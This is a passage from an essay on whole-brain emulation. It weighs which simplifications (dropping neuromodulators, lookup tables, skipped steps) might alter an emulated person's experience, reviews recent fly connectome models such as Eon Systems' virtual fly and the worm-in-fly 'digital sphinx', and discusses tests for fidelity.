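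The drug example also conflates the rules by which modulators act with the brain's state at a given moment. A connectome lacks both, but the missing state is no reason to model the brain in finer detail, just as a piano's atoms don't need modeling merely because its construction doesn't determine which tune someone is playing.

Leaving the modulators out would probably do obvious damage. Mandelbaum thinks wanting something involves feeling a certain way, so an emulation without such feelings might have no motivation to do anything. Even if it did act, an energetic person's emulation might be what he calls "a sickly sloth". Her friends would notice the change, so this is not a case of experience disappearing while behaviour stays the same.

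People who preserve brains for possible revival tend to put more weight on connections. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) report that 17 of 21 practitioners agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of neural connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details. The practitioners have an interest in the answer, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. The question also covered only how the brain stores memories. Connections and synaptic strengths might preserve everything someone knows about a funeral without preserving the chemistry that makes her sad when she remembers it.

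### The other jobs a neuron does

Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, argues that neurons do much more than turn incoming spikes into outgoing ones, which is the only job philosophers usually give an imagined replacement. Nitric oxide, a gas, spreads out from cells and affects others without using a synapse. Part of a neuron can release neurotransmitter without the whole cell firing. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, help to regulate synapses. In Cao's view, evolution has so thoroughly combined the processes that keep the brain alive with those that carry information that few other materials, if any, could do everything brain tissue does.

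A brain model that ignores how cells use energy could miss the effects of coffee. As cells use energy, a by-product called adenosine builds up and makes people sleepy, and caffeine works mainly by blocking the receptors for it. In *Permutation City*, Paul's brain model includes every caffeine receptor. But if the software had replaced his neurons with a formula that produced the right spikes and ignored their energy use, there would be no adenosine for caffeine to counteract. A programmer would have to add one rule to make Paul sleepy in the evening and another to make coffee wake him up. She could replace the other effects of energy use only if she knew about them.

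Cao reaches a similar conclusion to Block's for different reasons. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, explains that Block thinks biology contributes something to consciousness besides the functions it performs. Cao thinks those functions are all that matter, but that only biology can perform them. She can therefore accept Chalmers's principle that the same organisation gives the same experience, while doubting that a silicon brain could have the same organisation. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, gives up the idea of such neurons, which had once been one of his main reasons for caring about digital consciousness.

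Her argument is most effective against a chip in a living head, which would have to release and absorb the right gases. An emulation only has to calculate how much gas there would be. The objection that calculated gas is not gas applies to all computer emulation, including the most detailed. Building the neurons as physical circuits would not obviously answer that objection. Engineers have made chips with physical "neurons" since at least 1991, and *Duplicating the Brain* argues that physical neurons alone don't settle whether a chip could duplicate a brain.

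For those who accept that a fully detailed emulation would be conscious, Cao's argument is mainly a warning about the amount of computation required. She notes that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a massive amount of computation. If most of a neuron's functions depend on events at that scale, an adequate emulation might be possible in principle but never practical. She is agnostic, or even optimistic, about copying narrow abilities under restricted conditions, since fewer of the neuron's functions would matter. A simplified visual cortex might therefore recognise objects very well in tests but fail to tire, adapt or respond to a frightening noise as the original would.

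### Drifting apart and losing an ability

A simplified brain model will eventually do something that the original would not have done at that moment. That alone is not a fault, as a simple calculation shows. Take a number between 0 and 1 and repeatedly apply the rule

$$x\to 4x(1-x)$$

If one run starts at 0.3 and another at 0.300001, the gap between them roughly doubles at each step, and after about twenty steps the two runs are unrelated. But both continue to vary irregularly between 0 and 1, and both average about 0.5 in the long run. If the 4 is replaced with 3.2, the number soon settles into alternating between about 0.51 and 0.80.

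The two runs with the original rule have only diverged, but the run with 3.2 can no longer do what they do, even from a different starting point.

Brains also drift in this sense. Stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses, so one extra spike might change what a person does next. By Sandberg and Bostrom's noise standard, the emulation isn't at fault if the emulated woman orders tea on a day when her biological self would have ordered coffee, because her own brain, run a second time, might also have chosen tea. But noise in a healthy brain would not explain her losing the ability to learn a new name or feel afraid.

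The engineers can't distinguish the two cases by comparing the model with a single recording of her original brain, because it would fail to match in both. They would have to compare what she does over many runs, or test whether she still has the ability. They would also have to watch for slow changes, because a model could pass every test in its first week and then grow slightly more anxious every month when the original brain would not have.

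### Tests for a simplified brain

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) propose using functional tests to decide how much detail is worth including in an emulation. They assume that emulation will work and ask how its builders should choose among the many possible simplifications.

A detailed model of a neuron may divide it into thousands of compartments. Merging them makes the model's errors grow gradually, with no established point at which they become too large. Errors can also come from the brain data. If the software that reconstructs a brain from microscope images misses some synapses, the emulated person could wake up with amnesia.

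A simulation can also use longer time steps or less precise numbers. Doubling the length of each step typically halves the work, but if the steps are too long, neurons that should fire at slightly different times begin to fire together. Lower precision saves memory. With about $10^{14}$ synapses, storing one 64-bit number for each takes 800 terabytes, while an 8-bit number takes 100.

Linssen and Koene suggest testing at two scales. For networks of neurons, engineers would compare how often cells fire, how long they wait between spikes, how their activity is correlated, which patterns recur and how the network responds to stimuli. Several measures are necessary because one can be right while another is wrong. For example, neurons may fire the right number of times but fire together when they shouldn't.

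For the whole person, they would use psychological tests:

- In the N-back task, someone watches a series of letters and responds when one matches the letter a set number of places earlier, which tests working memory.
- In the Stroop test, she names the colour of the ink in which a different colour word appears, which tests whether she can ignore a distraction.
- Other tests would cover mazes, planning, language, musical or manual skill, and memories that only she would have.

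The aim is to match the original person's scores, not to improve on them. If she was dyslexic, her emulation should be too. Linssen and Koene also recommend testing soon after the emulation starts, because finding that you have no biological body could change anyone's personality, even if the model is accurate.

Small errors in a brain model can combine into a large one. Researchers have linked hundreds of genetic variations to scores on intelligence tests, each with a tiny effect. Similarly, simplifications of a cell's chemistry might each be acceptable alone but together make the model too inaccurate.

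Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient" for judging an emulation's fidelity. Nobody has agreed on which tests to include or how close the scores must be, and spikes are hard to interpret. Passing would show that the model matches the original on the abilities and measures tested, under the test conditions. That would be good evidence that the emulated person had kept those abilities, but weaker evidence about her experience, since the tests measure what she does and says and how her neurons fire. Failing would show that the simplified model was not equivalent to the original, but not necessarily that it lacked consciousness, since a person whose reactions slowed by a tenth of a second would still be conscious.

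An emulation could also change its level of detail while running, perhaps by swapping all the neurons of one type in one region for simpler ones and later swapping them back. This would be similar to gaze-based rendering, but it is harder to tell when a brain region is idle than where someone is looking. A woman with her eyes closed, for example, may still be using her visual cortex to picture her mother's face.

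### Storing the answers

Some shortcuts don't change a part's behaviour at all. For instance, if the same calculation keeps coming up, the computer can do it once, store the result and look it up afterwards.

Suppose part of the brain model has 30 inputs, each of which is on or off. There are $2^{30}$ possible combinations, or about 1.07 billion, and a table with one byte for each would fit on a cheap memory card. But what neurons do depends on what has happened to them recently. If the output depends on the inputs over ten time steps, the table needs an entry for every possible history:

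$$\left(2^{30}\right)^{10}=2^{300}\approx 2\times10^{90}$$

That is about twenty billion times the usual estimate for the number of atoms in the observable universe.

The table can be much smaller if the computer keeps a summary of past inputs. If ten on-off variables capture everything relevant about those inputs, the table needs only $2^{40}$ entries, or about 1.1 trillion, each giving an output and the next values of the ten variables. This summary gives the model an internal state, which the original also had.

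A real neuron can have thousands of inputs, so an exact lookup table for one neuron would be too large to build. Tables are more practical for small parts of a neuron. For example, a table could list how quickly a type of ion channel opens at each of a thousand voltages. If experience depends on organisation at the level of neurons, it should make no difference whether the computer calculates that rate or looks it up. Replacing the whole visual cortex with a table could make a difference, because it would reduce the interactions of a huge number of cells to a single step.

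### A mind made of tables

In 1981, Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that carries on an intelligent conversation only by looking up stored replies. In Pelczar's version, surgeons remove a person's brain and connect the nerves by radio to a computer with a vast set of spreadsheets. At each moment, the computer finds the row of the open sheet whose first column matches the current state of the body's senses. The second column gives the signals to send to the muscles, and the third gives the number of the sheet to open next. Whoever wrote the spreadsheets chose entries that make the body do exactly what it would have done with its own brain.

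Block concluded that the machine has no intelligence, and therefore that the right behaviour does not guarantee the right kind of mind. Most functionalists can agree, because the spreadsheets match the brain at the level of the whole person but contain nothing that corresponds to neurons affecting one another. On this view, Blockhead is a reason to avoid very coarse internal shortcuts, but it leaves open how detailed the match has to be.

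Cao, by contrast, thinks it is a mistake to credit Blockhead with the right functional organisation, because the laws of nature would not allow anything built that way to have it. Blockhead would need $2\times10^{90}$ entries for only 30 inputs, which supports her view of what anyone could build. This doesn't settle what would be true of the machine if it existed, but an engineer interested in real shortcuts may not need to know.

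Pelczar rejects Block's conclusion. He argues that any system with the same input-output properties as a person's brain has the same mental properties, whatever lies between the sensory neurons and the motor neurons. If he is right, almost any internal simplification would leave conscious experience unchanged, as long as the signals leaving the brain still depend in the same way on the signals entering it.

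For conscious experience, he relies on a version of Chalmers's dancing qualia argument, in which someone switches between two circuits and the person notices nothing. Chalmers's version replaces one part of the brain with another that has the same detailed organisation, and leaves the rest in place to form judgements. A table that replaced everything between the senses and the muscles would also replace the parts that form judgements. It would then be less surprising that nobody noticed a change, since the switch might have removed whoever could notice it.

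### Skipping steps

Conway's Game of Life, a much simpler grid universe than Egan's Autoverse, shows how a program can skip steps without error. Each cell of a flat grid is alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are, and all other cells die or stay dead.

Influence can travel at most one cell per step, so nothing outside a block of 8 by 8 cells can affect its central 4 by 4 cells within two steps. A program called Hashlife computes the state of those central cells two steps later and stores the result. It then combines such results into larger ones. For a block of 1,024 by 1,024 cells, it can store the state of the central 512 by 512 cells 256 steps later. Whenever the same block appears again, anywhere on the grid, the program looks up the stored result.

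The Game of Life can carry out any computation, so if a program can be conscious, some pattern of live and dead cells could be too. *Does a Simulation Really Need to Be Run?*, a post on John Regehr's blog, considers whether a conscious being in such a pattern could notice Hashlife skipping steps. She probably could not, because the rules of her world are the same and every state the program reaches is correct. But if skipping 256 steps is harmless, it is hard to say why the program shouldn't skip her entire life and produce only the final state of her universe. Regehr thinks the two cases differ only in degree, and is tempted by the idea that all mathematically possible worlds exist whether or not anyone simulates them.

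Hashlife also differs in kind from a program that jumps to the end of a life nobody has simulated. Hashlife works through the intermediate steps when a block first appears and skips them only when the block appears again, while such a program would never have computed the middle of the life. One of the post's readers similarly suggested that a simulation includes a death only if it contains, or could supply, information about that death.

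If two stretches of a simulated person's life were identical and the program computed them only once, it is unclear whether she would have the experience once or twice. Such repeats would rarely occur on a large scale in a brain model. Even 300 on-off variables have about $2\times10^{90}$ possible combinations, and a brain has vastly more variables, so a whole brain would practically never repeat itself. An engineer could make repeats more common by rounding each state to the nearest stored one, but this shortcut would be an approximation and would need testing like any other.

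A correct final result also doesn't show that a shortcut leaves experience unchanged. Regehr describes Time Warp, a method for simulations that run on many processors. Each processor runs ahead without waiting for the others. If a message arrives late, the computer goes back to the time when the message should have arrived and continues from there. The result is the same as without the method, but a simulated person might break her leg, go back to the moment before and break it again. As with Bostrom's reruns, going back would not undo any pain she had already felt. Regehr suggests that the problem may be that programming languages don't treat self-awareness as an effect that optimisation must preserve.

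### Deleting what a run never uses

Suppose a simulator records an emulated woman's afternoon in a garden and wants to run it again with exactly the same input and noise. No wasp came near her, so the circuits that would have made her flinch from one were never used. The simulator could delete those circuits, and the second run would still repeat everything that happened in the first.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin's "Computation and Consciousness" (1989) turns this kind of deletion into an argument against the view that running the right program is what makes something conscious. It combines that view with the assumption that whether a machine is conscious over some period depends only on its physical activity during that period. The argument goes roughly as follows:

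1. To run a program, a machine must be set up to respond correctly to other inputs as well as the one it receives. Otherwise a recording would count as running it.
2. Someone could build a simple machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, that goes through the right sequence of states for one particular input but could not respond to any other. Olympia is not running the program.
3. Someone could then attach backup machines, each ready to take over if the input differs at some step. With the backups, the whole assembly does run the program.
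4. If the input is the expected one, the backups never do anything, so the physical activity is the same with or without them.
5. If running the program is what produces consciousness, the idle backups make the difference between a conscious machine and an unconscious one. If only activity matters, they cannot.

Maudlin imagined a machine called Olympia, made of water troughs and a moving arm. Jamming one gear in one of its backups would stop the machine from running the program, and so would supposedly end its experience, even though that gear was never going to turn.

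One reply is that idle parts matter. A bridge is strong enough to carry a lorry even when no lorry is crossing it, and a brain's organisation may similarly include what it would do in other circumstances. According to integrated information theory, silent neurons can matter in roughly this way, though programs are not conscious. But a headache seems to be something that is happening, while a bridge's strength is only what it could do, so it would be strange if jamming an unused gear across the room could stop a headache.

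Kanai and Ma's requirement that such parts be "load-bearing" suggests a different answer. Olympia's backups do nothing, so attaching them would not give it the right organisation, and it would lack experience with or without them. This saves a version of the view that Maudlin attacks, but it means that running a program, in the loose sense of giving the right response to every input, is not enough for experience. It also requires some way of deciding which parts of a brain count as idle. The wasp circuits did nothing in the garden, but many of their neurons may have been doing something else.

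One could also accept that Olympia is conscious without its backups. But then a machine that merely replays a sequence of states could be conscious, which comes close to Moravec's conclusion that almost anything can implement a mind.

Whichever reply is right, a simulator rarely has a good reason to delete the circuits. During a live run, nobody knows in advance that there will be no wasp, so the person needs them. The program can keep them in memory without updating them until a signal arrives that would change them, just as it can skip an empty region of a Life grid. This saves nearly all the computation and leaves the circuits in the model, where they can still make her flinch if a wasp appears.

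## What do today's brain emulations leave out?

An engineer with a complete emulation could choose which circuits to simplify. Neuroscientists who model real brains today have less choice, and they leave out many things simply because nobody has measured them. Zanichelli and colleagues compared how much of five nervous systems researchers had mapped and recorded by September 2025:

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
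|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* (about 300 neurons) | All of it, in more than one animal | About half |
| Fruit fly (about 140,000 in the brain) | All of it | Tens of thousands |
| Zebrafish larva (about 100,000 in the brain) | Whole brain imaged, but corrections unfinished | About 80% |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | About a million, or 1% |
| Human | Less than a millionth of the brain | Tiny areas, in patients |

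The recordings are less complete than these percentages suggest. Most measure the calcium in each cell, typically 1 to 30 times a second, which is too slow to detect every spike. Recording chemical signals is even harder. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small molecules that neurons release to influence other cells, and no simulation of the worm includes them.

Researchers published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but no one can yet emulate the animal. In one experiment, researchers activated its neurons one at a time and measured how the others responded, across 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't follow the routes predicted from the wiring, because some travelled outside the synapses. A detailed 2024 model, BAAIWorm, includes 136 of the worm's neurons and reproduces its zigzag crawl. Zanichelli and colleagues scored such models on ten aspects of realism, and none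 did well on all ten.

They think only experiments can settle how much of the body an emulation has to include. A brain model needs some way to sense and act before anyone can compare its behaviour with an animal's, but they think a virtual body can provide this.

### A fly brain from its wiring diagram

The fruit fly is the largest animal in the table with a complete wiring diagram. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) presents a working model built from that diagram, with 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synaptic connections. For each pair of connected neurons, the model includes the number of synapses between them and a prediction of whether the first neuron excites or inhibits the second. The neurons are otherwise identical.

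Each one works like a leaky bucket. Incoming spikes raise or lower its voltage, which then drifts back towards a resting level. If the voltage gets 7 millivolts above rest, the neuron fires and starts again. Let $v$ be the voltage above rest and $g$ the incoming push, both in millivolts, with time in milliseconds:

$$20\,\frac{dv}{dt}=g-v,\qquad 5\,\frac{dg}{dt}=-g$$

Each spike from an excitatory neuron adds 0.275 to $g$ for every synapse it arrives through, and each spike from an inhibitory neuron subtracts the same amount. By the equations, a spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts, so a resting neuron needs simultaneous spikes through about 160 synapses to fire. Shiu and colleagues could freely adjust only the value 0.275. The other values came from the wiring data and earlier research.

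They tested the model mainly on feeding. When a hungry fly tastes sugar, it extends its proboscis, the tube it eats through, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts its largest segment. In the model, making the sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second activated MN9 in every run. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths, this happened in only 1 of 100 runs, so the result depended on the fly's actual wiring and not just on the network's size.

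Earlier research had suggested that a certain group of taste neurons attracts flies to salt, so Shiu and colleagues were surprised when these neurons discouraged feeding in the model. When they used light to activate the neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to extend the proboscis for weak sugar water. Strong sugar water overcame the effect, as the model had also predicted.

The model was right on 91% of the 164 predictions that could be checked. Some reports, including one by Futurism, give 95%, which may come from a single experiment on 106 types of neuron. The model predicted that 11 types would make the proboscis extend, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. It was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But most types of neuron have no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no" for every type would have been 87% accurate. Without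 this experiment, the model's overall accuracy falls to 84%.

Some of the model's errors can be traced to missing details. For example, a neuron called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis, but it doesn't have this effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second neuron, which inhibits a third that helps to activate MN9. Shiu and colleagues suggest that the second neuron may normally be active in a real fly, so Phantom could silence it and stop it from inhibiting the third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so Phantom has nothing to silence. Another neuron that the model got wrong, Usnea, probably relies on neuropeptides, which the model also leaves out.

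The model also leaves out the shapes of cells, direct electrical connections between neurons, and internal states such as hunger. It is close to the fourth of Sandberg and Bostrom's eleven levels, the spiking network, except that its synapse strengths never change, so it can't learn.

### Giving the fly a body

In March 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean itself and then eating. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* reports that Eon's chief executive seemed to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. An announcement on the website Human Progress attributes the fly's behaviour to "the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics".

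A few days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The company had connected Shiu's brain model, which it now describes as having about 140,000 neurons, to an existing virtual body called NeuroMechFly. The body has 87 joints, and its shape comes from an X-ray scan of a real fly. The program repeats four steps for every 15 milliseconds of simulated time:

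1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste neurons, for example, and imaginary dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The brain model calculates its response.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, including two for steering and one for forward speed.
4. Separate controllers turn those signals into movements of the body, which change what the fly senses next.

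Eon compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let someone predict where the car will go without simulating its engine. But a fly has more than a thousand neurons carrying signals from the brain to the body, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers also chose by hand how strongly dust should activate the touch neurons and how sharply the fly should turn when a steering neuron fires, and they admit that these choices were somewhat arbitrary.

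The controllers, which Eon adapted from ones trained to imitate real flies, stand in for the nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord. In a male fly, the cord has about 33,000 neurons, a fifth of those in the central nervous system. Eon's wiring diagram covers only the brain, and the X-ray scan supplied the body's shape but not its nerves. Eon's fly avoids the long paralysis that Sandberg and Bostrom feared from a generic spinal cord, because the controllers could already make the body walk before they were connected to a brain.

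There is now a wiring diagram of the fly's nervous system that includes the nerve cord. Neuroscience News' *Complete Drosophila Nervous System Mapped* reports that local circuits share control of walking and flying, rather than one centre issuing all the commands. Rachel Wilson, a neurobiologist who worked on the diagram, told The Transmitter that earlier ones were "kind of a brain in a vat". To use the new diagram, researchers would still have to work out how the nerves affect the muscles and how the body's senses affect the nerves.

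Eon included a separate model of the fly's visual system and passed its activity to the brain model, but the company calls this activity "decorative" because it has little effect on what the fly does. The fly finds its food by invisible taste cues, so if someone blanked out its entire visual field, it would presumably still walk to the food and behave almost as before.

Eon doesn't report measurements of how closely its fly's behaviour matches that of real flies. It says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone could produce everything a fly does.

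### Was it an upload?

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that the body model could hide errors in the brain model. The controllers produce a regular gait, so a badly timed signal from the brain still produces a normal step. The virtual world is also so simple that the fly may have only one sensible thing to do at any moment. The glowing neurons beside the fly in the video belong to the visual model, but a different model determines the fly's behaviour.

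In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga suggests that any random network connected to the body in this way might produce a walking fly. That is plausible, because virtual flies can walk without a copy of a fly's brain. The one in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* walks and flies, controlled by an artificial network trained on recordings of real flies.

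The criticism is less convincing for feeding. Eon uses MN9 to trigger it, and sugar almost never activated MN9 when Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring. A fly with shuffled wiring would probably have reached the food and not eaten it, unless the engineers had adjusted the connections to compensate. The evidence that the brain model does something useful therefore comes from the 2024 experiments, not the video. Eon could have made the video more informative by also showing the fly with shuffled wiring.

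Shiu agrees with some of the criticism. He told The Transmitter that the result is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Eon's fly doesn't meet the standard of the Carboncopies Foundation, which would expect an upload to have an individual animal's memories and the internal activity of a real brain, such as the signals a fly uses as a compass.

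The whole system is also probably not an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. Shiu's experiments give some evidence that the model's circuits for starting feeding and grooming work as they do in a real fly, but Eon used controllers in place of many of the fly's own circuits for walking.

### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, researchers at the University of Washington released a model that deliberately gave a virtual fly the wrong brain. *The digital sphinx* (Brunton, Abe and colleagues, 2026) connected the wiring diagram of a *C. elegans* worm, which has 302 neurons, to the fly's body. Sensors in the body measured the angles and movements of the fly's legs, and the program mixed these signals at random before sending them to the worm's 82 sensory neurons.

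An artificial network then translated the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tried out movements, scored them by how closely they matched recordings of real flies walking, and adjusted the network to improve the score. The worm's connections stayed fixed during training.

The resulting fly walked very realistically, with the right joint angles and coordination between its legs. But worms have no legs, and the worm's whole nervous system has fewer neurons than a fly has leg motor neurons. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce an animal's behaviour faithfully without reproducing its biology. They think the worm's wiring only supplied varied activity for the trained network to use, and that random wiring would have worked just as well.

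But they hadn't tested that last claim. In the public reviews of *The digital sphinx*, which the journal eLife published in August 2026, reviewers ask for comparisons with a shuffled worm brain and a random network. The journal's editors still call the evidence for the basic claim "solid".

Two reviewers also questioned whether the worm's brain was irrelevant. Worms crawl in rhythmic waves, so their circuits might have supplied a rhythm that the trained network turned into steps. Brunton and colleagues attribute the rhythm in their model to the fly's legs, whose sensors sent a signal back to the worm's neurons at every step. Running the model with random wiring would help show which explanation is right. One reviewer suspected that a worm's brain would be harder to adapt to less rhythmic behaviour, such as navigating by sight.

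The same reviewer asked how anyone could have recognised the model as wrong if they hadn't known in advance. Watching it walk would not have helped much. Suppose a faithful brain model would produce a realistic walk 99% of the time, and an unfaithful one with the same training would do so 90% of the time. A realistic walk would then be only 1.1 times as likely from the faithful model as from the unfaithful one. In the feeding test, by contrast, the real wiring succeeded every time and shuffled wiring once in a hundred, so success was about 100 times as likely with the real wiring. But even that test can't distinguish the model from one that has the same wiring and better chemistry.

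The experiment differs from Eon's demonstration. Brunton and colleagues trained a network to interpret the worm's signals, whereas Eon says it set the connections between brain and body by hand. The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, but Eon describes training only the controllers. A worm's brain might therefore fail in Eon's system without retraining. In both cases, though, something outside the brain model produces much of the walking.

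### Which details the behaviour needs

Shiu's model provides evidence about which details are unnecessary for reproducing some behaviours. It predicted fairly accurately which neurons trigger feeding, although it gave every neuron the same properties and ignored their shapes. But other behaviours may depend on details that a model leaves out. Real flies respond differently to sugar when they are full, while a model without hunger would respond the same way before and after a meal. Functional tests like those Linssen and Koene propose could reveal this difference, but only if they included a fly that had just eaten.

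Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with more detail than seems necessary. Researchers would record the activity, wiring and chemistry of the same small animal, build a model from all of it, and find out which parts matter. This would be harder in larger brains. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, but the mapping projects that Zanichelli and colleagues describe aim to cover only 2% to 3% of a mouse brain.

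None of these experiments measured experience. Nobody knows whether a fly feels anything, and a fly couldn't report a change in its visual experience. Eon's virtual fly also can't test whether functional equivalence is enough for experience, because it isn't functionally equivalent to a real fly, even in its overall behavior. For example, a real fly flees when a dark shape suddenly expands in its view, but Eon hasn't yet given its virtual fly a way to escape.

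## Could anyone detect a loss of experience, and why would it matter?

In *Permutation City*, Durham experiments on his Copy, Paul, to find out whether the way a computer runs a simulation affects the experience of the person in it. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, Paul notices no difference when Durham computes his states at longer and longer intervals, then in a scrambled order, and finally on thousands of groups of processors around the world.

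In one run, Paul counts aloud while the computer computes ten seconds of his life in reverse order. It starts with his brain state at the end, including his memory of having counted, and then produces earlier and earlier states. To Paul, the count runs forwards as usual.

*Dust*, a web page criticising the novel's premise, objects that nobody could calculate the final state, including Paul's memories, without first calculating the states that led to it. Egan, in *The Dust Theory*, a set of answers to readers' questions, agrees that this would almost certainly be impossible. He suggests that the computer could instead calculate the ten seconds in order, storing the numbers in some obscure code, and then produce the states backwards in the usual code. But if the code makes no difference to experience, Paul has already lived through the ten seconds before the backwards run begins.

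### Why Paul's report proves nothing

Egan also concedes that the experiments "prove nothing". Paul's starting state determines his final state, however the computer gets there. Even if scrambling the order wiped out his experience, he would still have a memory of an ordinary count and say he had felt nothing unusual. Paul realises this in the novel, but he and Durham still want to try, in case something surprises them.

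Probability theory gives the same answer. Let $R$ be Paul's report that everything felt normal. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{loss}\mid R)}{P(\text{no loss}\mid R)}=\frac{P(R\mid\text{loss})}{P(R\mid\text{no loss})}\times\frac{P(\text{loss})}{P(\text{no loss})}$$

Paul would give this report whether or not he had lost any experience, so the first fraction on the right is 1. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance of a loss should still think so after a thousand such reports.

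If a shortcut leaves a person's functional organisation unchanged, questioning her won't reveal a loss of experience, however clever the questions. That organisation determines what she says, does and remembers, and also what she concludes when she examines her own experience. An engineer could inspect the machine and see that the calculations had changed, but would need a theory of consciousness to know whether the change affected her experience.

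Researchers test such theories on living people, often by comparing brain activity when someone reports seeing a face with activity when she doesn't. The results can help show which activity in a living brain goes with experience. But a person who stops reporting the face has also changed functionally, so the results can't easily show whether that activity matters because of its function or because of something else that all living brains share.

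Durham draws a much larger conclusion from his experiments. He reasons that if Paul's experience survives any scrambling, cause and effect must be irrelevant to it, so states scattered anywhere in space and time could make up a conscious life. This idea, the dust theory, closely resembles Moravec's view that a rock can implement a mind. *Dust* argues against this that something would have to pick out the right states in the right order, which would take as much computation as the theory was supposed to avoid.

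Egan himself doesn't take the theory very seriously. He argues that if every arrangement of dust that contained an observer were real, most observers would be surrounded by chaos, whereas our universe is orderly. This order is better evidence than Paul's count, because the universe could have looked different.

### Tests for each kind of shortcut

To check whether a shortcut preserves the brain model's input, engineers should record the person's movements once, play them through the room with and without the shortcut, and compare the signals at the optic nerve, both cell by cell and in total. If they let both versions run freely instead, the two brain models will drift apart and the person will soon be looking at different things.

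This test doesn't require a running brain model, so engineers can try thousands of sudden turns of the head without putting anyone through them. But even if 10,000 random sequences of movements produce no mismatch, the true failure rate could be as high as 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the shortcut would fail nearly twice a day if she made a new sequence of movements every ten seconds for sixteen hours a day. The engineers also need a detailed version for comparison, and they may be able to produce one only for a single room or a few minutes.

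A shortcut changes the signals even if the person doesn't notice it, so the obvious test is to show her both versions. She could see them at once, so that she doesn't have to rely on memory, with the left edge of her view in colour and the right edge grey while she looks straight ahead. Or she could take the odd-one-out test that Wallis and colleagues used, with two detailed views and one simplified one. If she guessed on each of 60 trials, she would get about 20 right, and she would get 28 or more right only about 2% of the time.

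If she does no better than chance when she is trying hard, the two versions are probably metamers for her. If she can tell them apart, she can describe the difference and say whether she minds. But the test makes her attend to the edge of her vision, so it doesn't show what she experiences there when she isn't attending to it.

Engineers could also run a test that is impossible with a living person. They could save the state of her brain model, run the next second with colour at the edge of her vision, then rerun it from the saved state without that colour. Comparing the runs would show how far into her brain the difference spread. If the difference disappeared in the earliest stages of vision, it probably wouldn't affect her experience. If it reached areas that respond to colour but she reported nothing, the engineers would face the same problem Block faced with G.K., whose brain responded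 to a face that he denied seeing.

If the brain model is simplified, the emulation's abilities and reports should be compared with the original person's, using tests like those of Linssen and Koene. They advise testing the emulation soon after it starts. Another reason to do so is that a replica would diverge from its original over time, as *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) points out. The original person should also have taken the tests several times beforehand, to show how much her own scores vary.

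Her reports could be misleading if the simplification also changes what she compares her experience with. Suppose coffee tastes weaker to her than it did, but her memory of its taste has weakened too. She would sincerely say that it tastes the same. Engineers could reduce this risk by simplifying the brain areas for taste first, and asking her how coffee tastes before they change her memory or anything else.

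An emulated mouse can't answer questions about its experience. In a magazine feature available through MacSurfer, Sandberg suggests judging whether an emulation is conscious from its brain activity, as scientists do with living animals. This method might show that a simplified model never enters anything like a normal waking state, but the results wouldn't persuade someone who thinks simulated brain activity is never conscious.

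### What the tests would miss

If people experience more than they can report, as the overflow view holds, asking the emulated person can't reveal everything she experiences. A cautious simulator could use a stricter standard, requiring activity throughout her visual system to stay the same within its normal noise. Removing the colour would fail this test even if she never noticed.

Her reports would be even less reliable if the simulator could erase her memory of a glitch. Suppose the wall in front of her goes blank once a week, and each time she notices and panics, and then the simulator erases the memory. After ten years she has panicked about 520 times but says she has never noticed anything wrong, so the simulator could wrongly claim that the glitch went unnoticed.

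This problem is easier to solve than overflow because she did notice the blank wall, and may have screamed. An outside inspector could receive a record of everything she said and did at the time, before the simulator could edit her memory. The inspector would also have to check the program, in case it altered her brain model before she could react.

### Three ways a shortcut could harm someone

Knowing about the shortcuts might distress an emulated person, as it does Paul in the novel's prologue, even if every signal reaching her brain model was correct. The simulator could prevent this distress by keeping the shortcuts secret, but she would then be wrong about something important in her own life, and she might find out.

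Surroundings or bodily responses that feel wrong are a different problem, because she could complain about them and the simulator could fix them. For example, her food might have no texture, or her heart might not speed up when she was frightened. Gizmodo reports a talk in which Sandberg said that dull surroundings might need improvement.

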